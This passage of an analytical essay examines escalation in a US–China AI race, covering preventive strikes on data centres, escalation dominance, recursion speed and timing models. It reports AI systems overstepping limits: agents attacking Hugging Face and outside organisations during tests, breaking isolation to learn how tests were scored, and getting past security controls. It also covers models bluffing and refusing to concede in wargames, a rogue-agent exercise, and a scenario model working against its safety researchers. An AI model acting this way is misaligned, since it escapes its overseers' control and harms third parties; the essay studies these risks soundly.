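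American critics objected mainly to the idea of a preventive strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres because of how China might use them in future. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and why China would not then be justified in bombing American data centres. An earlier talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, had complained that such ideas were taking hold in capitals around the world and called them irresponsible. It predicted, however, that pre-emptive war would become more tempting as governments came to believe that AGI could bring a permanent advantage.

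Chinese commentators treated the report as a sign of official thinking. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and pointed out that Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House. It also warned that if a country could label another's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat, no digital infrastructure would be safe. Guancha, a Chinese news site, accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking China. Chinese planners cannot be sure how closely a think tank's report matches the US government's plans. According to Dir.bg, Stokes did not examine how China would probably respond to a bombing, and the value of any option on his list depends on that response.

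### The balance at each rung

China has more ways to respond than Iraq or Iran did. Brookings (2026) reports that China has infiltrated American critical infrastructure, including systems the United States would need to intervene in a war over Taiwan. It has also built up precision missiles for use against American ships and bases in the region.

American AI projects may also be exposed through their suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing components could have Chinese "trojan horses" in its data centres, and that moving the supply chains home would take years. It does not establish that China has planted any. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* goes further and accuses Chinese developers of sabotage. But the best-known method it describes, training a model on the answers of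 an American one, copies technology without damaging it.

The United States can strike the Chinese mainland with conventional missiles and bombs. As Delaney pointed out, China has few ways of striking the American mainland that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear. The United States may still struggle in the war that followed. Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Out of Ammo* that it no longer has enough weapons to counter China's growing arsenal, or the industry to make them quickly. This shortage matters less for a first strike on a few data centres than for the months after it.

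The table combines this evidence with the earlier cases. Most of its entries are judgements, and those about sabotage are little better than guesses, because governments hide their access and their weaknesses.

| Rung | What the United States can do | What China can do | Cost of acting | How sure of the effect | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch from satellites; harder to get inside Chinese laboratories | Watch from satellites; get inside poorly secured American laboratories | Low, unless the rival mistakes it for preparation to attack | Good for buildings, poor for algorithms | Probably China |
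| Denial | Withhold chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing | Withhold rare earths and other minerals | Lost trade and counter-controls | Good for supplies, poor for the quality of models | United States over AI; about even in bargaining |
| Covert sabotage | Use long experience of cyber operations | Exploit hardware suppliers and existing intrusions | Low while secret, high if exposed | Poor for both | Unclear |
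| Open cyberattack | Disrupt data centres and their power | Do the same, and disrupt other American infrastructure | Retaliation against civilian systems | Moderate for a short disruption, poor for a long one | Unclear |
| Kinetic strike | Hit data centres on the mainland | Hit American bases in Asia and chip factories in Taiwan | Probably war | Good for a building, poor for a project | United States against the rival's homeland; China close to its own coast |
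| Nuclear attack | Devastate China | Devastate the United States | Possibly national destruction | Devastation is nearly certain, limits are not | Neither |

To have escalation dominance, a side must be winning in one row and its rival must have no better row to move to. If the United States stops China from renting chips and China's leaders decide that this threatens their survival, they can respond with sabotage, where the American advantage disappears. If Washington then bombs a Chinese data centre, China can attack American bases nearby, and at higher levels of escalation neither country can protect its cities. China faces the same problem. If it uses a spy inside an American laboratory to corrupt a training run, the United States can cut off more chips or threaten targets in China that have no close equivalent within China's reach.

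On this evidence, neither side has escalation dominance. The United States comes closest to it through denial, but only in a dispute that China does not think is worth escalating.

### Stakes and resolve

The best-known recent criticism of the concept, *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance* (Fitzsimmons, 2017), centres on that condition. It considers wars that the United States might fight on behalf of allies. China's leaders might believe that their regime would not survive defeat over Taiwan, while Americans would be defending regional stability and their own credibility. Superior weapons would not settle such a crisis, because the side that cares more will run greater risks. An American president who could win at every level of escalation might still decide that winning was not worth the danger, and a Chinese leader who guessed this would not concede.

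Fitzsimmons has four further objections. First, the conventional forces of the United States and its rivals are now close enough that either side might expect to win, and a rival that doubts American superiority won't be deterred by it. Second, leaders in a crisis are short of time and information, and the stronger side may underestimate the weaker side's resolve. Third, new weapons have made it harder to tell which attacks are more escalatory. He asks whether a cyberattack on the American grid is more or less escalatory than missile strikes on bases in Europe. Fourth, announcing a goal of dominance alarms rivals in peacetime. The Chinese reaction to Stokes's report, which had called only for an exercise, is a small example.

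A conflict over AGI would change the first objection more than the others. The United States would be acting for itself, so its resolve might match China's. But the side that is behind would probably care more, because it would be fighting to avoid subjection while the leader fought to keep an advantage. This helps explain why Delaney thought Washington would more likely than not back down after effective Chinese attacks, despite having stronger armed forces.

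Defenders of escalation dominance can answer that resolve depends partly on capability. A government with no usable option at some level of escalation must either give in or escalate much further, and its enemy knows this. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) gives an example from an exercise at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in which players faced nuclear escalation three weeks into a war over Taiwan in 2030. The American side was at first reluctant to risk escalation, and it lost the conventional war. Keay and Peters judged that its caution had been counterproductive.

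One exercise, designed to find gaps in American forces, cannot show how China would behave. Its organisers also concluded that a nuclear war confined to the region might settle nothing, which weakens the case for escalation dominance. American success could just as plausibly lead to nuclear use. A CNAS commentary (2025) argues that a fast, successful American campaign could panic China's leaders into a nuclear demonstration over open water before they lost their remaining forces. An American attack meant only to disable data centres would carry some of the same risk if it also damaged the networks China uses to command its forces.

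The defenders make a good case that the United States should have options, but their reasons for expecting China to concede are weak. Even Fitzsimmons wants the United States to keep a wide range of nuclear, conventional and cyber forces that it can use in measured ways, though he thinks it should stop trying to convince every rival that they will always be inferior. In a dispute over AI, options that China can see and Washington can reverse, such as suspending access to rented computing, fit this advice best.

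### Why an approaching lead may invite an attack

The table describes 2026, but AGI may affect the balance mainly through what each side expects. If one country seems likely to gain an advantage at every level within two years, the other has more bargaining power today than it will ever have again. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, explained in 1995 why such a shift can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. The rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had the strength.

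Fearon also contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection whose contributors disagree about how far AGI would change the balance. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive, since a country could not test a disarming attack realistically, and its target could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect their controls from outside networks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worries that a state would feel compelled to strike first if it believed its deterrent was about to fail. Karl Mueller of RAND explains that both can be right because governments act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken fear of a disarming attack can start a war as easily as a correct one.

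Whether a weaker country attacks can depend on how likely it thinks its rival's lead is to be decisive. In a simple example, two countries dispute something worth 100. The weaker one expects that attacking now would win it a share of 40 with losses of 20, for a net gain of 20. If it waits, it expects to get 35 if the rival's lead is ordinary and 5 if the lead is decisive. If it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is *q*, waiting is worth 35 − 30*q*, so attacking looks better whenever *q* is above one half.

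Mueller describes three approaches to averting a preventive attack, each of which changes a different number in the example. A state can protect its project so that an attack would achieve less, threaten retaliation so that the attacker would lose more, or make peace more attractive through transparency or an agreement to share technology.

| Change | Attacking now is worth | Waiting is worth | The weaker state attacks if *q* is above |
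|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 35 − 30*q* | 50% |
| Protection cuts the share won from 40 to 30 | 10 | 35 − 30*q* | 83% |
| Certain retaliation raises the cost from 20 to 30 | 10 | 35 − 30*q* | 83% |
| Retaliation is only half as likely | 15 | 35 − 30*q* | 67% |
| Sharing raises the worst outcome from 5 to 15 | 20 | 35 − 20*q* | 75% |

The fourth row is why Mueller regards attribution as such a problem. An attacker who might escape blame has less to fear from retaliation, so sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination become more attractive than missiles. The last row works only if the weaker state trusts the offer. Technology it has already received is worth more than a promise of future benefits, for the reason Fearon gave.

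Protection may work less well in practice than in this example, because it takes time and the rival can see it coming. If China learned that American developers would move their most important work into hardened sites next year, it would have a reason to act this year. Both sides could avoid much of this problem by hardening their sites gradually, well before either expected AGI.

Frelinger and Mueller offer another way to make waiting tolerable. Under their rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival might build, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. A country that expects to cope with a rival's lead has less reason to start a war to prevent it. But nobody can prepare with much confidence for capabilities that do not yet exist, and the strategy would not reassure a government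 that believed a rival's lead would be decisive.

The same reasoning applies to Washington if China makes the sort of surprise breakthrough that Stokes considers. After decades of military superiority, American leaders might be more alarmed at the prospect of losing it than the leaders of a country used to being weaker. They might also trust their forces to keep a strike on data centres limited. Whichever country is ahead is in most danger of being attacked before it becomes dominant.

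Sarah Kreps, who wrote the first paper in the RAND collection, sees the danger as a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead, when governments would be prone to miscalculate. In the example, an ambiguous lead leaves room to disagree about the value of *q*. Alarming intelligence, a laboratory's boast or a failed negotiation could then move a government from waiting to attacking, even though the rival's project had not changed.

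### Simulated leaders on Kahn's ladder

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested escalation by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose what to announce and what to do from a ladder adapted from Kahn's, which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. It made the two choices separately, so it could bluff or deceive.

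At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and crises escalated faster when each side found the other's threats credible. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

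These results count against escalation dominance, which depends on the losing side conceding once it sees that it cannot win, but they are weak evidence about governments. The models had no cities to lose and may have responded as if the crisis were a game or a story. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and the disputes did not involve an AI project. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what is known about human decisions. The results are more relevant to a different danger, that officials in a crisis might take advice from a model that almost never recommends giving way.

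### When the opponent is an AI

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise deals with an attack that no government ordered. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario with different participants, whom RAND chose for their careers and knowledge. A run lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. They played the senior officials of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser, and had to recommend to the president how to respond.

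The scenario has two turns. In the first, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government cannot tell who is behind it. In the second, about a week later in the game, analysts attribute the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and damaging economies, armed forces and society, and nobody knows their goals. They also control some robots, drones, and water and power systems.

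Players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. The responses they wanted to China, terrorists or a rogue AI were too different for the government to pursue together. For example, a president who blamed China might threaten Beijing and cut off contact, but one who blamed an AI would probably need Beijing's help to find it. If the United States had first wrongly blamed China and retaliated, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe its new explanation or to let Americans examine their networks.

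Many players thought that current American capabilities would be inadequate, and that an AI which had spread so widely might be almost impossible to stop. They asked for three things:

- faster analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts
- more resilient infrastructure, including secure communications and backup systems
- a plan, written before any crisis, for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down

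The exercise cannot show what would happen in such a crisis. The second turn was the same whatever players recommended in the first, so a bad decision had no consequences. Nobody played China or the AI. Players knew the exercise was about AI, so they probably thought of a rogue system sooner than real officials would. Smith and colleagues compiled their findings from notes of the discussions, and RAND plans to look for trends only after many more runs. The players' dependence on attribution is the most persuasive result, because it follows from the nature of the problem as much as from what they said.

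An escalation ladder works differently against an AI of this kind. Kahn's rungs were mostly ways to bargain, which requires an opponent that understands a threat, believes it and has something to lose. An AI could in principle meet those conditions. Payne's models reasoned about threats, and an AI might value its own survival or a project that depends on human cooperation. But nobody in the RAND scenario knew the agents' motives, so nobody could know what to threaten or offer. Until someone found out, the only useful measures would be ones that disabled the agents directly.

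A small first step would then have little value as a warning and might give the AI time to copy itself elsewhere. Governments would have reason for restraint only because the measures would harm their own populations. Disconnecting some infected machines would do little harm, but shutting down whole data centres would interrupt banks and hospitals, and cutting off networks or electricity across a region could kill people. Governments could rank these measures by severity, but the ranking would reflect that harm and not how much each measure angered the opponent. Firebreaks need the cooperation of both sides, so no one could count on them.

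In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI that surpasses human abilities to cause "an immediate and total disruption to strategic thought". The RAND players requested much more ordinary things, such as backups and a rehearsed shutdown plan. These would also help against a Chinese cyberattack, so a government could justify them without first deciding which threat is more likely.

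Even when the opponent is an AI, the United States would have to consider other governments. If some of the agents were running in a Chinese data centre, American officials might want to disable it at once, but China would still regard that as an attack on China. They would need to act quickly against the AI but cautiously towards China, even though any action would target the same building. The safest course would be for China to shut down the data centre itself, but Chinese officials would have to accept American evidence within days or hours, and an AI capable of deception might be forging evidence of its own.

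## Speed: whether there is time to climb the ladder

Climbing a ladder one rung at a time is slow, because a government has to wait after each step to see whether its rival gives way. Kennedy and Johnson had almost four years to think about China's bomb, and the planners of Stuxnet spent years on a single measure. If AI systems took over AI research, a rival's project might change more in a few months than China's bomb programme did in those four years. Gradual pressure would then work only if governments started early or took each step much faster than they usually have.

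### A race with dates

The best-known account of such a race is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, stays just ahead of a Chinese one, DeepCent. It is fiction, so it can't show what governments would do, but it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and was written to predict events as accurately as possible. Unlike the MAIM papers, it gives dates for the measures.

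| Date | What the governments do | Months since previous row | Speed-up of OpenBrain's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI companies, plans to steal OpenBrain's model and discusses a blockade or invasion of Taiwan | | 1.5 times |
| February 2027 | China steals the model; US cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage; both sides move forces around Taiwan | About 7 | 3 times |
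| August 2027 | The US tightens chip controls and asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres; Chinese overtures about a treaty lead nowhere | 6 | 25 times |
| October 2027 | American officials consider strikes or a last-minute treaty | 2 | About 50 times |
| December 2027 | OpenBrain has superintelligence, if it has kept racing | 2 | |

The last column compares progress in algorithms with what human researchers would achieve alone. At a speed-up of 25, more than six years' worth of algorithmic progress would occur during a three-month diplomatic exchange. Overall progress would be slower, because the supply of chips would still grow at its ordinary pace.

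The two governments in *AI 2027* don't really escalate step by step. The theft, the cyberattacks and the troop movements all happen in February 2027. The American cyberattacks fail partly because China has already disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Neither side takes a comparable step for the next six months, and by August the next measure under discussion is a missile strike.

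The October debate also reverses the usual MAIM story, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. Here the leader considers attacking because it wants to slow down safely. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that their newest model is working against them and want to stop using it. DeepCent is only two months behind, so officials fear that America would lose its lead by slowing down unless it sabotages the Chinese project, probably with strikes, or negotiates a treaty.

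Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since pushed their dates back. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do all the programming work of a leading AI company's best engineer. They still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

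A later start gives governments more time to prepare, but not necessarily more time once the recursion begins. The scenario allowed from the start that the changes it placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### How long a rung takes

On each rung, a government has to observe what its rival is doing, decide on a response, carry it out and wait for an answer. Suppose observing takes a month, deciding and acting take two weeks each, and waiting takes another month. Each rung then takes three months, and four rungs take a year.

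Real cases have varied widely around that figure. In 1964, about three weeks after the CIA identified China's nuclear test site, Johnson's advisers decided against attacking the country's nuclear sites. The 2026 rule on renting chips gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. The American ceasefire announcement came hours after Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid, while Stuxnet operated for years without a response.

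The rival's AI keeps improving during the climb. A common measure is the task horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If the ladder has *n* rungs that take *r* months each, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*nr*/*D*) during the climb. Four rungs of three months each, with a doubling every four months, allow three doublings, or an eightfold increase. A horizon of 16 hours at the start would be 128 hours at the end, a little over three working weeks.

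The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *AI 2027* cites figures of seven months for 2019 to 2024 and four months after that. At seven months, the year-long climb brings only about a threefold increase. METR, the American research organisation behind the measure, estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which would give a seventeenfold increase. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, put it at 4 to 4.5 months.

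The calculation shows how quickly intelligence about a rival's models goes out of date. By the fourth rung, a government would be negotiating over a model that its rival had probably replaced. However, a model that can handle tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous, and the calculation doesn't show when it would cross a red line.

### How long a recursion takes

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt".

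The table shows how many complete rungs would fit into recursions of different lengths. The nine-month row matches the time in *AI 2027* between AI taking over all the programming and the arrival of superintelligence.

| Length of recursion | If a rung takes three months | If a rung takes one month | If a rung takes one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 months | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 9 months | 3 | 9 | 39 |
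| 2 years | 8 | 24 | 104 |

If Abecassis is right, a government would have to complete each rung in about a week, which is hardly long enough to confirm that a recursion has started. Within Hendrycks and Khoja's range, a government with two years could try every measure on the MAIM ladder and negotiate after each, while one with three months could perhaps disrupt the project once. A single disruption might stop a recursion, but it wouldn't allow the graduated exchange of warnings that makes a ladder safer than a sudden attack.

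Delaney expects China to have time to notice and respond if development takes months to years. He also points out that if development is too slow, China could keep up and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. A slow recursion therefore gives governments more time to climb the ladder gradually, but less reason to climb it. Most of the danger lies at intermediate speeds, when a recursion is fast enough to give one country a commanding lead but slow enough for the other to see it coming.

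A government that expects a recursion to last only weeks can also give up on stopping the project or attack before the recursion begins. An early attack would target a project that hadn't crossed the red line, with weaker evidence and a weaker legal case. Belief in a very fast recursion could therefore cause a war even if the belief is wrong.

### Automated AI research in 2026

By autumn 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, but people still directed the research. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks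 that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reported less favorable results from an independent test. It gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both of the results the agents produced. Good engineering speeds up research only if a person or an AI can tell which results are worth having.

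Evidence of faster overall progress is mixed too. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than it did before, but the new pace has been fairly steady, at 14 or 15 points a year. If automation were already speeding up further automation, the yearly gain should be growing. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam found no clear improvement in how OpenAI's models performed on real research tasks. METR's task horizons can't settle the matter, because its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

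These findings count against the claim that a recursion had begun. They are weaker evidence about how fast one would go, because progress could stay steady while people choose the questions and check the answers, then speed up once they no longer need to. For now, months to years looks more likely than weeks, but nobody has observed a recursion.

### Starting near the top

A government with less time has to be more selective about which measures it tries. Suppose secret sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of stopping a rival's project, an open cyberattack 40 per cent and a missile strike 70 per cent, and these chances are independent. The government wants the best chance of success and uses the milder measures first.

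| Time available | Measures tried, in order | Chance of stopping the project | Chance that it comes to a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rungs | Sabotage, cyberattack, strike | 86% | 48% |
| Two rungs | Cyberattack, strike | 82% | 60% |
| One rung | Strike | 70% | 100% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar set. As time runs out, the chance of success falls only moderately while the chance of a missile strike more than doubles. With time for only one attempt, a government that refused to use missiles would have a 40 per cent chance of success, much lower than if it were willing to use them. Rivals would know this and might doubt a promise to start with milder measures.

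The example also assumes that the project's owner never gives way. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show the United States where China's red lines were and leave time for a settlement. If the United States stopped after the first warning, the chance of a missile strike would be much lower than in the table. But a fast recursion would not leave it time to notice the warning, attribute it to China and change course.

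### Taking several steps at once

A government can save time by overlapping its measures. In the three-month example, officials could prepare all four rungs during the first six weeks and then allow six weeks to carry out each one and wait for an answer. The climb would take seven and a half months instead of twelve, and the rival's task horizon would grow less than fourfold instead of eightfold.

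Preparing one measure while another is under way does little harm as long as the rival doesn't mistake the preparation for the attack itself. It is much more dangerous to start a measure before the rival has answered the previous one. The government could then finish in three and a half months, but the rival would have no chance to concede before the missiles arrived and would struggle to tell which of its actions had provoked which response.

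In *AI 2027*, the White House does much of this in August 2027. It tightens chip controls and asks for a strike plan. It also restricts OpenBrain's internet connections, wiretaps the company's employees and considers seizing other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain to use. Each step has its own purpose, but a Chinese official who learned about all of them in the same month could easily conclude that the United States was preparing for war.

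### Deciding in advance

Governments can also save time by making decisions before a crisis. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want contingency plans for it, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to stop a rival. The president would still have to decide whether to use such a plan. A standing order to sabotage any project that appeared to start a recursion would be faster, and it might deter better because the rival would know that the sabotage didn't depend on a leader being willing to order it during the crisis.

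Standing orders risk acting on false alarms. In the earlier monitoring example, an order to act on a single alarm would hit an innocent project about seven times in ten. Waiting for a second alarm would make mistakes much rarer, but it would bring back the kind of delay that a standing order is meant to remove.

Delegating the decision to a machine would save even more time. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding is nonbinding and does not cover conventional strikes or cyberattacks on data centres. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, reports that Chinese experts worry about AI intensifying escalation. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that AI elsewhere in the system may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on.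 A president might keep formal control while machines made most of the judgments. If the machines also gave advice, it could be as unyielding as Payne's simulated leaders were.

### The Chinese ship

An incident during the 2026 war with Iran may show how this could happen. According to a CNN report relayed in The Intercept (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*), false intelligence produced with AI nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

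CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and American aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, found the mistake and called off the operation.

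Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the information originated responded to CNN, so the episode has no official confirmation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the ship's name and the exact date are not public, and that nobody can tell from the available evidence whether boarding it would have led to a clash. One source said the report "almost started a war". Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, though that would have required a long series of further mistakes.

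Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains CNN's concern that people might make momentous decisions based on false information from AI. The chatbot itself gave no orders and controlled no aircraft. A false report that a Chinese laboratory had begun a recursion could go through the same channels and would be harder to check than a ship's cargo. If CNN's sources are right, the mistake did no lasting damage because someone still had time to check the report, but a government hurrying to stop a recursion might skip that step.

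### Attacks that nobody ordered

AI agents have also broken into other organisations' computers without being told to, and the evidence for this is much stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

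People had given the agents a hacking task but had not chosen these targets. Biddle compares the incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after launch, and he objects to commentators who conclude that the software has bad intentions. A victim attacked by a rival's AI may care little about that dispute, because it has to decide quickly whether the rival's government was responsible.

In RAND's terms this would be accidental escalation. The usual remedy is tight control of one's own forces, but these agents belonged to a private company, OpenAI. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

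If the target had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have asked Washington for an explanation that week. American officials would have denied any involvement, believing wrongly that they were telling the truth. Beijing could then have taken the attack for the first rung of an American campaign and responded with the second, and the later correction would have looked like a cover story.

A fast race makes such accidents more likely, because companies would run more agents with fewer people watching them, and it leaves less time to resolve each one. Governments could limit the damage by agreeing in advance to report and investigate unexplained intrusions together, though each would have to reveal something about its networks.

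### What could restore the time

Some parts of AI development will remain slow even if research speeds up. In *AI 2027*, by September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Together they do roughly the work of 15 million top researchers, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times, because the company lacks the chips to run enough experiments. If the chip shortage were worse than *AI 2027* assumes, recursive self-improvement would take longer.

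A superintelligent system would also need factories, materials and tests to turn its designs into weapons, so the project's rivals might still have time to act after the recursion ended. But they would be acting against a country advised by a superintelligence. A slow supply of new chips would not stop a recursion that ran on chips already in place. It would matter more after an attack, because replacing a destroyed data centre could take months or years. That delay makes physical attacks more effective, which gives governments more time but also a stronger reason to use force.

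Governments can also climb the lower rungs years in advance. The United States began restricting chip exports in 2022, and intelligence agencies already monitor foreign laboratories. If a government has completed two of its four rungs before the recursion starts, the other two take six months. If the rival's task horizon doubles every four months, it grows less than threefold in that time.

But measures taken that early no longer work as warnings. A Chinese laboratory that has been under chip controls for years won't see them as a response to its latest training run. The first new step it notices may be sabotage. To act early and still give warning, a government would have to say in advance what it would do next and why, or save some mild measure, such as cutting off rented computing, for the crisis.

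A pause in AI development would gain time more directly. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for the United States to slow development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but opponents ask what China would do meanwhile and fear losing an American lead they put at about six months. If each rung takes three months, that lead leaves time for two. OpenAI has shown that a company can stop at short notice. It suspended part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after its agents got past security controls. Such a pause reassures a rival only if inspectors or good spies can confirm it.

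If China kept working during an American pause, it would catch up, as opponents of a pause fear. Yet Delaney points out that the threat to China comes from the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities. If Chinese models stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to end up powerless and has less reason to attack. Giving up part of a lead could therefore make the United States safer from sabotage, though it would not reduce the danger that either country loses control of its AI.
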